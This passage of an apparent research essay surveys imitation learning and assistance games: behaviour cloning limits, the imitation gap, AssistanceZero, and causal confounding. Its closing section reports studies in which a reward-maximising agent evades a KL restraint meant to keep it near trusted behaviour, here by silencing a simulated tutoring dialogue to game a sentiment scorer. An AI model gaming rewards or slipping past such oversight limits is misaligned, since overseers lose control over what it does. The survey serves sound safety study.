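The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's is also smallest when the robot always fails ($x = 0$), where it equals $\log 20$, about 3. It is infinite for any $x$ above zero, because the person never stacks slowly. The log-loss used in behaviour cloning is infinite for every $x$, because the robot can't stack quickly, but the only term the robot can influence, $-0.05\log(1-x)$, is also smallest at $x = 0$.

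Christiano adds that the robot is hardest to tell apart from the person when it always fails, but that depends on the measure used. An observer who sees a single trial and makes the best possible guess about who performed it will be right 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or fails on 5% of trials and stacks slowly on the rest. So at least one natural measure of likeness permits the useful robot, though it doesn't favour it. People want the robot to do, in Christiano's words, "a thing that the human never does".

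### Learning from many people

All these examples involve a single partner or partners who behave alike. Most clones learn from many different people, and such a clone can outperform every one of them. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) set out five ways this could happen. The simplest is that people make different mistakes, which cancel out.

Suppose that in some chess position each player picks the best move 40% of the time and each of six different bad moves 10% of the time. A plain copy also picks the best move 40% of the time. A copy that always takes the most common move gets it right every time. Engineers can move between the two with a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, which in its usual form changes a policy $\pi$ into

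$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the policy is unchanged. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the most likely action, which amounts to a majority vote among the people in the data.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say a model transcends its experts when it earns more reward than the best expert who contributed to its training data. They prove that a plain copy can't do this if every expert contributes equally in every situation. The copy's policy is then the average of the experts' policies, so its reward is the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. Lowering the temperature lets the copy beat the best expert, provided the most common action is better on average than what that expert does.

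Researchers tested the idea on human chess games from Lichess, training models to predict the next move using only games by players up to a set rating. Two models, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. For the first model, lowering the temperature below 1 raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish, from 37.8% to about 40%. Much of that gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play soundly until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

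A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass that rating. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, and they did find less variety in the common positions they could measure. A player rated 1000 may play much like a 1500 player who makes random errors, which cancel out in a vote. But a 1500 player lacks knowledge that a 2000 player has, and a vote can't supply it because it is missing from all the players' moves.

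Mistakes that people share don't cancel out either. If the players in the example above had made the same tempting blunder the other 60% of the time, the low-temperature copy would make that blunder every time.

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examined this with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and their errors were random, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. In a second setup, the experts had specialities and wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough of these experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each knew 1% of the facts. In effect, it answered each question as an expert likely to have written about it would, which is the second of Cunningham's five mechanisms.

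### Whether a crowd yields an action nobody took

A majority vote can only select an action that somebody voted for. In the temperature formula, an action with probability zero stays at zero for any $\tau$, and an action with a very small probability becomes rarer as $\tau$ falls. A model trained on a thousand workshop partners who all know the order would still choose between the red and the blue part on wet days, and would average 1.70. In the network game, a vote among the 600 people would remove the only good idea any of them had. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the effect "does not offer any evidence" that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

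A clone can still assemble a new plan from familiar steps, which can help a lot in tasks with many steps. By about the sixteenth move, most chess games have reached a position that appears nowhere else in the data, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Even if 1000-rated players might make each move in a game of 1500 strength, they would be very unlikely to play the whole game.

Abreu and colleagues came closest to testing for something entirely new, by asking questions that needed two facts when no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know which town a person was born in, and another who founded the town. The model was trained on the individual facts and on 80,000 two-fact examples, each within one expert's knowledge. It got 34% of the new questions right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right type. Varying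 the wording of the training text raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Accuracy passed 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step first, although each step was then a fact that some expert knew.

So imitation can produce an answer that nobody in the data could have given. But these questions never appeared in the training data, and nothing there counted against the right answer. The crate is the opposite case, because wet floors come up in one round out of five and the partner does something else every time. A clone may produce an untried action in a situation its data don't cover, but in a situation they cover well, training makes that action less likely. Abreu and colleagues also note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which the players in the network game needed.

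Cunningham's remaining mechanisms involve more than copying. One is that a model may learn patterns people have missed. He imagines a language model trained on astronomical records, and suggests that it would answer a direct question about where Venus will be as a person would, but might complete a sentence reporting an observation of Venus more accurately than any person could. The first prompt requires predicting what people would say, and the second requires predicting the world. Another mechanism is that people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced, so a model that has learned their judgements can search for the answer they would rate highest. Either kind of prediction could reveal the value of the crate, but to benefit from it the agent would have to stop copying and choose the action with the best predicted result.

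### Adding rewards after copying

Many developers first train an agent to imitate and then improve it with reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. The agent can then learn actions that were missing from the examples it copied, but it may still miss some. If it never tries an action, it gets no reward for it, so training doesn't reinforce that action. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing an action on each attempt has only about a 10% chance of trying it at all in 1,000 attempts.

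Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, measured this in chess. They took a strong network that had learned by imitating a search program, not people, and trained it further through about two thousand steps of self-play. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. In the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. The extra training recovered no solutions that the original network had given a probability below about 0.05. Longer training might have recovered some of them, but the network's early imitation still determined which moves it could discover.

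A common remedy is to reward the agent for varying its choices. In chess, this wastes most of the effort on moves that no strong player would consider, so Miłosz and colleagues instead penalised the network for dropping moves that the original network rated as promising. This preserved more of the difficult solutions, but they acknowledge that it can't lead the network to strong moves to which the original gave almost no weight.

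The workshop has only four actions, so an agent could try each of them a few dozen times and find the crate. An agent that knew the scoring rules could calculate that the crate is worth 0.8 without trying anything. In a larger task with unknown scores, the agent has to experiment, and its partner never takes some of the actions because they are dangerous.

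## Copying a partner who knows the goal when the agent does not

In the workshop, the partner knew two facts that the agent didn't. In an assistance game, the partner knows the goal itself, so its recorded actions show how to behave when the goal is certain. Because the agent is uncertain about the goal, its best action is often one that the partner would never take.

### Averaging over goals

Let $h$ be everything the agent has observed so far, including the partner's moves, and let $P(\theta \mid h)$ be the probability it gives to each goal. The most accurate copy the agent can make is

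$$\bar\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, \pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$$

This is the average over hidden context from the workshop, with the goal as the hidden fact. An agent that acts on its beliefs averages something else. It works out the average score of each action across the goals and takes the action with the highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, v(a; \theta)$$

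where $v(a;\theta)$ is the number of points action $a$ earns if the goal is $\theta$.

Suppose the partner is setting up a hall, and there is so much furniture to carry that the two can't duplicate each other's work. The agent gives a 70% chance to a lecture, which needs rows of chairs, and 30% to a dinner, which needs tables. The partner would put out whichever the event requires. A copy that samples from the average therefore puts out chairs 70% of the time and tables 30% of the time, whatever the event, and is right with probability

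$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

An agent that always puts out chairs is right 70% of the time. With any number of goals, an agent that picks a goal at random in proportion to its beliefs is right with a probability equal to the sum of the squares of the probabilities it assigns to the goals. An agent that always picks the most likely goal is right with a probability equal to the largest of them. The two agents do equally well only if all the goals that are still possible are equally likely.

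Lowering the temperature easily reduces this loss, though the remaining problems are harder to fix. At a temperature of 0.3, the copy puts out chairs about 94% of the time and is right about 68% of the time.

### Why the copy never asks

An agent can sometimes score higher by asking its partner or choosing an option that suits several goals than by acting on the goal it thinks most likely. Suppose the right furniture earns 1 point. The agent can also ask the partner, which loses it 0.1 points, or bring benches, which suit either event moderately well and earn 0.6. The table gives average points for a single round, first if the agent loses nothing for bringing the wrong furniture and then if it loses 3 points because someone has to carry the furniture back.

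| What the agent does | Wrong furniture costs 0 | Wrong furniture costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the copy | 0.58 | −0.68 |
| Backs the likeliest goal | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Waits | 0 | 0 |
| Brings benches | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Asks, then acts | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Asking is best in both columns. If the partner can't answer, choosing the benches is best when mistakes carry a large penalty. Waiting earns nothing in a single round, but it can help when there is a second. If the partner's first move reveals the event and a mistake loses 3 points, an agent that waits and then acts earns 1 point over the two rounds, while an agent that immediately acts on the most likely goal earns 0.8.

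A partner who knows whether the event is a lecture or a dinner does not ask what it is, wait to find out, or bring benches to be on the safe side. Each of these actions therefore has probability zero under every goal. Averaging over the goals still gives zero, however unsure the agent is, so the support limit rules out all three actions.

People ask, wait and hedge when they are unsure, so recordings of helpers who don't know the goal can contain all three. An agent can also create situations that reveal the goal. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) describe a maze in which a human heads for a target while the agent unlocks doors without knowing where the target is. Each choice of doors makes the human take a different route, and each route rules out some of the possible targets. In their experiments, an agent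 that chose its policies in this way estimated the reward much better than one that watched the human in a fixed environment. They don't want the agent to mimic the human, because cooperation "may require both agents to perform entirely different tasks".

### The imitation gap

The same averaging occurs when engineers train robots and game-playing agents. Often, a teacher program with a complete map demonstrates a task to a student that will have only a camera. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between their policies the imitation gap. They prove that a student that minimises the log-loss, and is free to learn any policy, learns the teacher's policy averaged over whatever the student can't see. The teacher corresponds to the partner in the formula above.

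In one of their examples, an agent faces several doors, say four. The first pays 1 point but needs a code, which the agent can learn only by trial and error. Of the other three, one pays 2 points and two cost 2 points each, and the good door changes from game to game. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it at once. A student that copies the teacher opens one of the three at random and averages

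$$\frac{2 - 2 - 2}{3} \approx -0.67$$

An agent that can't tell the three apart does best by learning the code and opening the first door every time, which earns 1. The teacher never uses that door. Choosing the most likely door doesn't help, since all three are equally likely.

When Weihs and colleagues trained agents on this task, those trained by imitation averaged −0.59 points. Those trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0, presumably because they learned to avoid the bad doors without ever finding the code. Combining the two methods, either one after the other or in fixed proportions, gave −0.17.

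Their own method, ADVISOR, averaged 1. It trains a second version of the student purely by imitation and measures, in each situation, the distance $d$ between that version's choice and the teacher's. A small distance means that the student's own observations are enough to reproduce the teacher. The main student then gives imitation a weight of

$$w = e^{-\alpha d}$$

and gives the remaining $1-w$ to reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls. It copies the teacher where it can see what the teacher's choice depends on, and elsewhere it learns from the score.

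Averaging can also make the student much slower in a task where no single action is dangerous. In another example, the student starts in the middle of a line with the goal at one end and can see only a short distance. The teacher knows which end is right and labels every position with the correct direction. Half of these labels point left and half right, so the student wanders at random until an end comes into view. If each end is 10 steps away and the student can see 1 step, it takes 81 steps on average to see an end and 91 to reach the goal. An agent that picks a direction and keeps to it needs 19 on average.

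Weihs and colleagues trained students on a two-dimensional version with teachers that could see different distances. Students performed close to optimally when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further. However, the largest differences did not always produce the worst students. The gap also appeared in a standard test not designed to show it, in which an agent searches a simulated home for a named object. Imitation succeeded in 13.6% of trials, reinforcement learning in 31.6% and ADVISOR in 29.9%.

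### Better teachers can produce worse students

If the teacher's extra knowledge is the problem, a teacher that knows less could be better to copy. *Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers of both kinds. The students were navigation models that searched scanned homes by camera for every object of some type, such as all the chairs, within a limited number of steps. One expert knew where every object was and only had to plan a route. The other knew only what it had seen so far and what kinds of rooms tend to contain chairs, so it had to search. The table gives the percentage of objects found in homes that neither student had trained in.

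| Searcher | 150 steps | 400 steps | 800 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert that knows every location | 91.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Its student | 28.3 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 65.5 |
| Expert that has to search | 45.7 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Its student | 31.6 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 72.7 |

The expert that knew more scored higher than the other expert at every length, but its student scored lower than the other expert's student. The second expert also planned room by room instead of object by object, so Meher and colleagues warn that they can't attribute the difference to information alone. The 95% confidence intervals for the two students also overlap.

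*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that copying an informed teacher suppresses the search for information. It studied models that answer questions about small details in large pictures. These models are trained to match a teacher that receives the relevant part of the picture already enlarged. The base model used its zoom tool on every question. Students trained with four published methods used it on 7% to 59% of questions, and said "yes" to false claims about the pictures 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the base model. The students had learned the teacher's confidence and its habit of answering without zooming, even though they did not receive the enlarged view.

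The analysis by Dai and colleagues shows why better fitting can't help. In the notation used here, with $\pi_H^\theta$ for the partner's policy under goal $\theta$, the average mismatch between the partner and any goal-blind agent splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H^\theta \,\|\, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H^\theta \,\|\, \bar\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_A)$$

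More data and a larger model shrink the last term. The term before it depends only on what the agent can observe, so in the hall it stays at about 0.61 until the agent learns something new about the event, for example by asking. The proposed remedy therefore trains three things separately. The student learns what to answer from the teacher, where to zoom from a reward for finding the right region, and when to zoom from its own wrong answers. A small model trained this way still zoomed on 87% of questions and scored about 5.5 percentage points higher across six tests than a model trained only by imitation.

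Other remedies adjust the teacher or add assumptions about what is missing. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a grid where the teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells and walks straight to the goal, while the student sees only the three cells ahead and has to keep turning to look. The teacher never turns to look, so the student can't learn to do so by copying it. *RAIL* (2026) addresses such gaps by restricting the teacher, during its own training, to information that the student can also recover. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), the designer specifies the likely penalty for exploring in advance, and the agent weighs it against what it could learn.

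Restricting what the teacher knows works when the teacher is a program, but in a shared-goal task the partner is a person, and the designer can't make a person forget the goal. The designer can instead record people who don't know the goal, or have the agent act on its own beliefs rather than copy.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues compared these options in a single house-building task. The building area is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. The human sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant doesn't. Either player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. A correct placement or break adds 1 point to the shared score, and an incorrect one generally subtracts 1. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had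 fewer than 20.

The two players can't talk, so the assistant can't ask about the plan. It can wait and watch, or start with work that depends little on the plan's details. For instance, once the human has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof.

Training an assistant for this game requires a simulated human, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. The table shows how four kinds of builder performed when building alone. Log-loss measures how badly each model predicted the actions of real people building alone, so lower is better.

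| Builder | Log-loss | House built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |
| Clone of all the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |

The clone predicted people best but built much more slowly than they did, probably because its small errors accumulated. The model trained without human data built far faster than people and predicted them very badly. The clone with planning, which used a method called piKL, built at close to human speed and predicted people well, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose it as the simulated partner.

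Their next-action predictor copied the human without knowing the goal, and sampling from it at a temperature of 0.3 made it passive. For example, suppose the human does nothing on 20% of turns and places a block on the other 80%, but the predictor can't tell which of ten positions comes next. It then gives doing nothing a probability of 20% and each placement 8%. At a temperature of 0.3, it does nothing on about 68% of turns. It waits because the probability of placing a block is split among ten positions, whether or not a mistake would do much harm.

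The second assistant imitated the experienced player who had acted as a helper. That player couldn't see the blueprint either, so the imitation gap doesn't explain this assistant's results. Scarce data may explain them, since Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings without much success.

### How AssistanceZero works

For the third assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a cloned human as the partner. The plain version built 0% of the house. Most early placements were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The best version built 7% after several adjustments, including a reward for only the assistant's own actions. That reward also changes the task, because an assistant that earns points only for its own work may gain by keeping the human from working.

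They concluded that PPO had trouble learning both what the goal was and what to do about it from a very noisy score. AssistanceZero separates these two problems. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search over possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the score, but an assistant isn't told what the human will do next or which blocks are correct, so AssistanceZero predicts both.

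1. A neural network with a memory reads the history of the game. For every position in the grid it gives a probability for each type of block, which is its belief about the goal. It also predicts the human's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the points still to come.
2. The search tries out an assistant action $a$ in imagination. It picks the one with the highest value of

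$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

   where $Q$ is the average result of trying $a$ so far, $\pi$ is the network's suggestion, $N$ counts earlier tries and $c$ sets how much to explore. Actions that look promising or that the search has rarely tried come first.
3. It draws a human action from the predicted ones and works out what the grid would look like after both moves.
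4. It estimates the points for that step by averaging the score over the possible goals.
5. It continues from the new position until it reaches one it hasn't examined, asks the network how many points are likely to follow, and updates $Q$ for every action on the way there.
6. After repeating steps 2 to 5, 100 times in training and 20 times in the tests, it favours the action it tried most often.

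During training, the assistant played 256 games at a time with a simulated human. The simulator had the true blueprint and the human's actual moves, so the network could learn to predict both. The network also learned to suggest the actions the search favored. With the cloned human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The human took 158 building actions instead of the 200 it needed alone, and the pair finished more of the house than the human did alone. These results did not change when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and let the trained network act on its own. A version without memory made no net progress on the house, as one would expect if the assistant has to infer the goal from what it has seen the human do.

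Step 4 uses the same average as the rule for acting on beliefs in the hall. If the network gives a 70% chance that a block belongs in some position, placing it there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance is 40%, placing it is worth −0.2, and waiting is better. The next-action predictor would instead have to predict whether the human is about to place that block. Suppose a block almost certainly belongs in the far wall, but the human won't get to it for ten minutes. Placing it is worth nearly a full point to AssistanceZero, but the next-action predictor gives that move a tiny probability. Step 3 also lets the search estimate the value of waiting, because the network updates its belief about the goal after each simulated human move.

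### Results with simulated and real partners

For the main comparison, each assistant worked with the simulated human that combined cloning and planning.

| Assistant | House finished | Partner's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Next-action predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitator of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

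Neither imitator saved the partner more than about five actions, while AssistanceZero saved it 66. But AssistanceZero had trained with this partner, and the imitators had not. In other tests, assistants made by the same method usually still reduced the work of simulated humans they had not trained with, without leaving the house less complete.

The test with real people therefore matters more. Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving the imitator an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections.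 For example, when it had built a wall too high and the human broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

People did not play with the next-action predictor in this test, so the evidence against it comes from simulation. The imitator they did play with might have been much better with more recordings of a human helper, and the human models were also based on little data. The study also covers only one kind of task, with an exact, unchanging blueprint and a score that a program can calculate. Few people who want help with a document or a kitchen could provide such a blueprint or score.

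Laidlaw and colleagues also had no baseline trained on human preferences. In that method, which most chatbots use, people compare outputs and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. They argue that it fits the game poorly because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a rater can hardly judge whether a step left was better than a step up. That is a fair reason to omit it, but without the comparison the study can't show that assistance games would beat it.

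### When the agent infers the wrong goal

AssistanceZero learns alongside a fixed human model. In real work, both sides adjust, and the person may choose actions partly to inform the agent, as in the office-supply example. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues produced the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for repeated games of this kind. Over many rounds, the pair's average score approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have scored. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow one of the algorithms too, so the result is more useful for understanding how hard the problem is than for designing agents that help people.

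A robot that infers goals sensibly can get stuck even in a small game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) considers a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and each have one more to place. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only $b$.

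The person places a block at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Someone who wanted A would certainly have made this move, and someone who wanted B would have made it half the time. The robot's belief in A therefore rises to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If the robot's initial probability $b$ for shape A was 0.3, its updated probability is 0.46. It still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been certain of B. For any initial $b$ below one third, the person can't get shape A whatever they do.

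Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume instead that the person picks moves partly as signals. Someone who wanted B could have made that unmistakable by placing a block on top, without losing any reward. A block at the side must therefore mean A, so the robot becomes certain of A whatever it believed before. They prove that in games like this one, where players can signal clearly without losing reward, a single round of this reasoning leads to the best possible joint play.

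Whether it helps depends on the person. If 30% of people want A and the robot knows this, the robot completes the wrong shape this often:

| Robot's assumption | Person acts as if alone | Person chooses moves as signals |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts as if alone | 30% | 30% |
| The person's moves are signals | 35% | 0% |

A person who wants B and puts the first block at the side without thinking about the robot will mislead the second robot, and half of those who want B would do that. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the idea only by calculation, so they have no data on how many people would signal. They argue that the second robot is better even if its assumption is wrong, because with it each shape has a move that reliably produces it, and people can learn which move that is.

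## Repeating actions the partner deliberately avoids

An agent can know exactly what its partner wants and still do something its partner deliberately avoids. In the workshop, the partner never uses the saw when the floor is wet, but a copy of that partner uses it on four out of five wet floors. Christiano's claim that a copy never does anything the person wouldn't do holds here only if we ignore whether the floor is wet, since the partner does use the saw when it is dry.

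### A wet floor the copy can't see

Because the copy saws in 80% of rounds whatever the floor is like, its points per round from sawing are

$$\underbrace{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 2}_{\text{dry floor}} + \underbrace{0.2 \times 0.8 \times (-10)}_{\text{wet floor}} = 1.28 - 1.60 = -0.32$$

The parts the copy fetches in the other rounds add 0.10, for a total of −0.22. The partner earns 1.60 a round from the same saw and has no accidents, because it checks the floor first. The copy saws without checking and has an accident in 16% of rounds, so it has about an 83% chance of at least one accident in ten rounds. Lowering the temperature makes this worse, because the copy then saws every time and averages −0.4.

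Letting the agent see the floor raises the copy's score to 1.70, but the sensor has to be accurate. Dry floors are so common that even if the sensor is right 90% of the time, 31% of its "wet" readings come from dry floors. The partner saws in those rounds, so the copy learns to saw on 31% of "wet" readings. It then averages about 0.80 points a round, no more than an agent that has no sensor and always brings the crate. An agent that used the same sensor but always sawed on "dry" readings and brought the crate on "wet" ones would average 1.45.

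A copy that remembers its moves gets the same average score as one without a memory, even if the floor stays wet or dry all day. One accident should then be enough to stop the sawing until tomorrow, but in the records, whenever the partner sawed in the first round, it sawed all day. The copy saws in the first round with probability 80%, treats that as a sign that the floor is dry, and keeps sawing.

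Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion. In their example, an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and which holds a frog. A model trained on the expert's choices picks a box at random, then becomes certain that the prize is inside, because the expert only ever opened the right box. The remedy is for the agent to learn from the results of its own actions and never from the fact that it chose them. If $f$ is the state of the floor, $a$ the agent's action and $o$ the outcome, its belief should be

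$$P(f \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(f)\, P(o \mid f, a)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action the agent chose itself. Ordinary conditioning would include a further factor, $P(a \mid f)$, for how likely the partner was to take that action on that floor. Without it, the agent has at most one sawing accident a day. Ortega and colleagues note that the designer has to know the causal structure, meaning which facts influence which. The agent also needs to know what a saw does on a wet floor, and the partner's records can't supply that because the partner never tried it.

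### When a copy can match its demonstrator

Designers can sometimes work out in advance whether a hidden fact will make a copy perform worse than the demonstrator. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives a test that uses a causal diagram, which has arrows from causes to effects. The designer looks for a set of facts the agent can observe that, once fixed, leave the demonstrator's choice linked to the score only through the choice's own effects. If such a set exists, a copy that uses only those facts does as well as the demonstrator. If none exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee that performance for any policy.

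The workshop example fails the test because the floor affects both the partner's choice and the reward for sawing. If the saw worked equally well on any floor and the partner merely disliked wet shoes, not seeing the floor wouldn't hurt the copying agent, which would earn as much each time it sawed as its partner does.

The paper's main example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings show the positions and speeds of cars, but not the tail lights that drivers respond to. In a simplified version where every quantity takes one of two values, the driver always scores 1 and the agent that copies the driver averages 0.5.

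They then ran an experiment with synthetic data in which the recordings also showed when a car on the left was braking. That car's driver responded to the same tail light, so its braking helped to predict what the demonstrator would do. But the weather affected both the braking and the score. A copy that used the braking therefore tied its own speed to the weather, which the demonstrator had not done. The total difference between the copy's distribution of scores and the demonstrator's, which is zero if they match, was 0.2937 for the copy that used everything it could see and 0.0018 for one that ignored the braking car.

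The floor and the weather are different kinds of hidden fact. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden facts that the expert can see, which give it privileged information, from those it can't, which create false correlations in the demonstrations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers both kinds in one framework and shows that two earlier accounts of hidden context dealt only with facts the expert can see.

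*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests much longer tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The compass readings help predict the expert's turns in the recordings, but once the wind changes, an imitator that relies on them runs into walls.

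| Success rate | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| Four ordinary imitators | 0% | 0% |
| The same four methods, ignoring the compass | 74.1% to 90.7% | 7.3% to 58.9% |

The difference was smaller for a simulated humanoid disturbed by earth tremors. In its medium maze, ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded in 5.4% of trials, and cloning without the misleading sensor in 10.4%. When conditions matched the recordings, the ordinary imitators did about as well as the others and sometimes better, so testing only in those conditions would not have revealed the problem. The remedy requires the designer to know the causal diagram. Tagor and colleagues knew it because they had built the maze, but few people could draw one for a real environment such as a kitchen.

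### Actions missing from the records

Even when an agent sees everything its partner sees, it can't be sure that the partner would never take a certain action. A learner that predicts exactly zero for an unseen action has an infinite log-loss if the partner later takes it, so a careful learner keeps a little probability in reserve. Laplace's rule does this by adding one imaginary observation of every action. With $K$ possible actions and $N$ observations, of which $n(a)$ are of action $a$, it predicts

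$$p(a) = \frac{n(a)+1}{N+K}$$

With four actions and 100 observations, an action the partner has never taken gets 1/104, or just under 1%. An agent that samples from this prediction for 500 rounds, without learning anything further, takes the action at least once with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{103}{104}\right)^{500} \approx 0.99$$

and about five times on average. To bring the chance of even one occurrence down to 1%, it would need about 50,000 observations. The rule also treats all unseen actions alike, because a count of zero doesn't reveal whether the partner avoids the action or never thought of it.

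A designer could set all very small action probabilities to zero. This works in familiar situations, though it also removes useful actions that the partner rarely takes. In a new situation, there are no counts of the partner's actions on which to base the cutoff.

### How optimisation amplifies a small probability

A plain copy takes these unlikely actions only occasionally. But developers also use copies to restrain other agents, by training an agent to maximise a reward while limiting how far its behaviour may diverge from a model that predicts a trusted person. This is meant to stop the agent from exploiting flaws in the reward in ways the person never would. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this restraint can fail, because a good predictor must assign some probability to actions the person would never take.

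Their predictor is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program that might be producing the person's actions. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then updates the weights as records come in. One of these programs matches the person's behaviour exactly until the first snowfall, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the records contain no snow, they provide no evidence against this program.

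The proof generalises this example. Take any program in the mixture, and make a longer one that gives the same predictions until some event $E$ happens for the first time, then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. The number of extra bits is at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, $U$ is the reward to maximise, $v$ is the reward the policy has to beat, $\xi$ is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The longer program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Until $E$ happens, both programs fit the records equally well, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. After $E$, an agent can follow the high-reward policy for the rest of its life while diverging from the predictor by at most $\Delta$ bits in total.

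If $\Delta$ were 20, the predictor would give the switch a probability of about one in a million. An agent that sampled from the predictor would almost never make the switch, but an optimiser with a budget of 20 bits could make it every time.

More records of the trusted person barely help, because $\Delta$ doesn't depend on the number of records. Extra records only use up some of the simple events that could trigger the switch, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events run out extraordinarily slowly.

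Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so no real system can run it. The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists within the budget. It leads to harm if policies that come close to the maximum reward are harmful and the agent is capable enough to find one.

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the predictor that restrained the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when an automatic scorer rated the student's replies as more positive. The teacher's divergence from the predictor over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

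The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scorer gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, then needed very little to maintain it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it only partly succeeded. Even so, 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubted that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who kept ignoring remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

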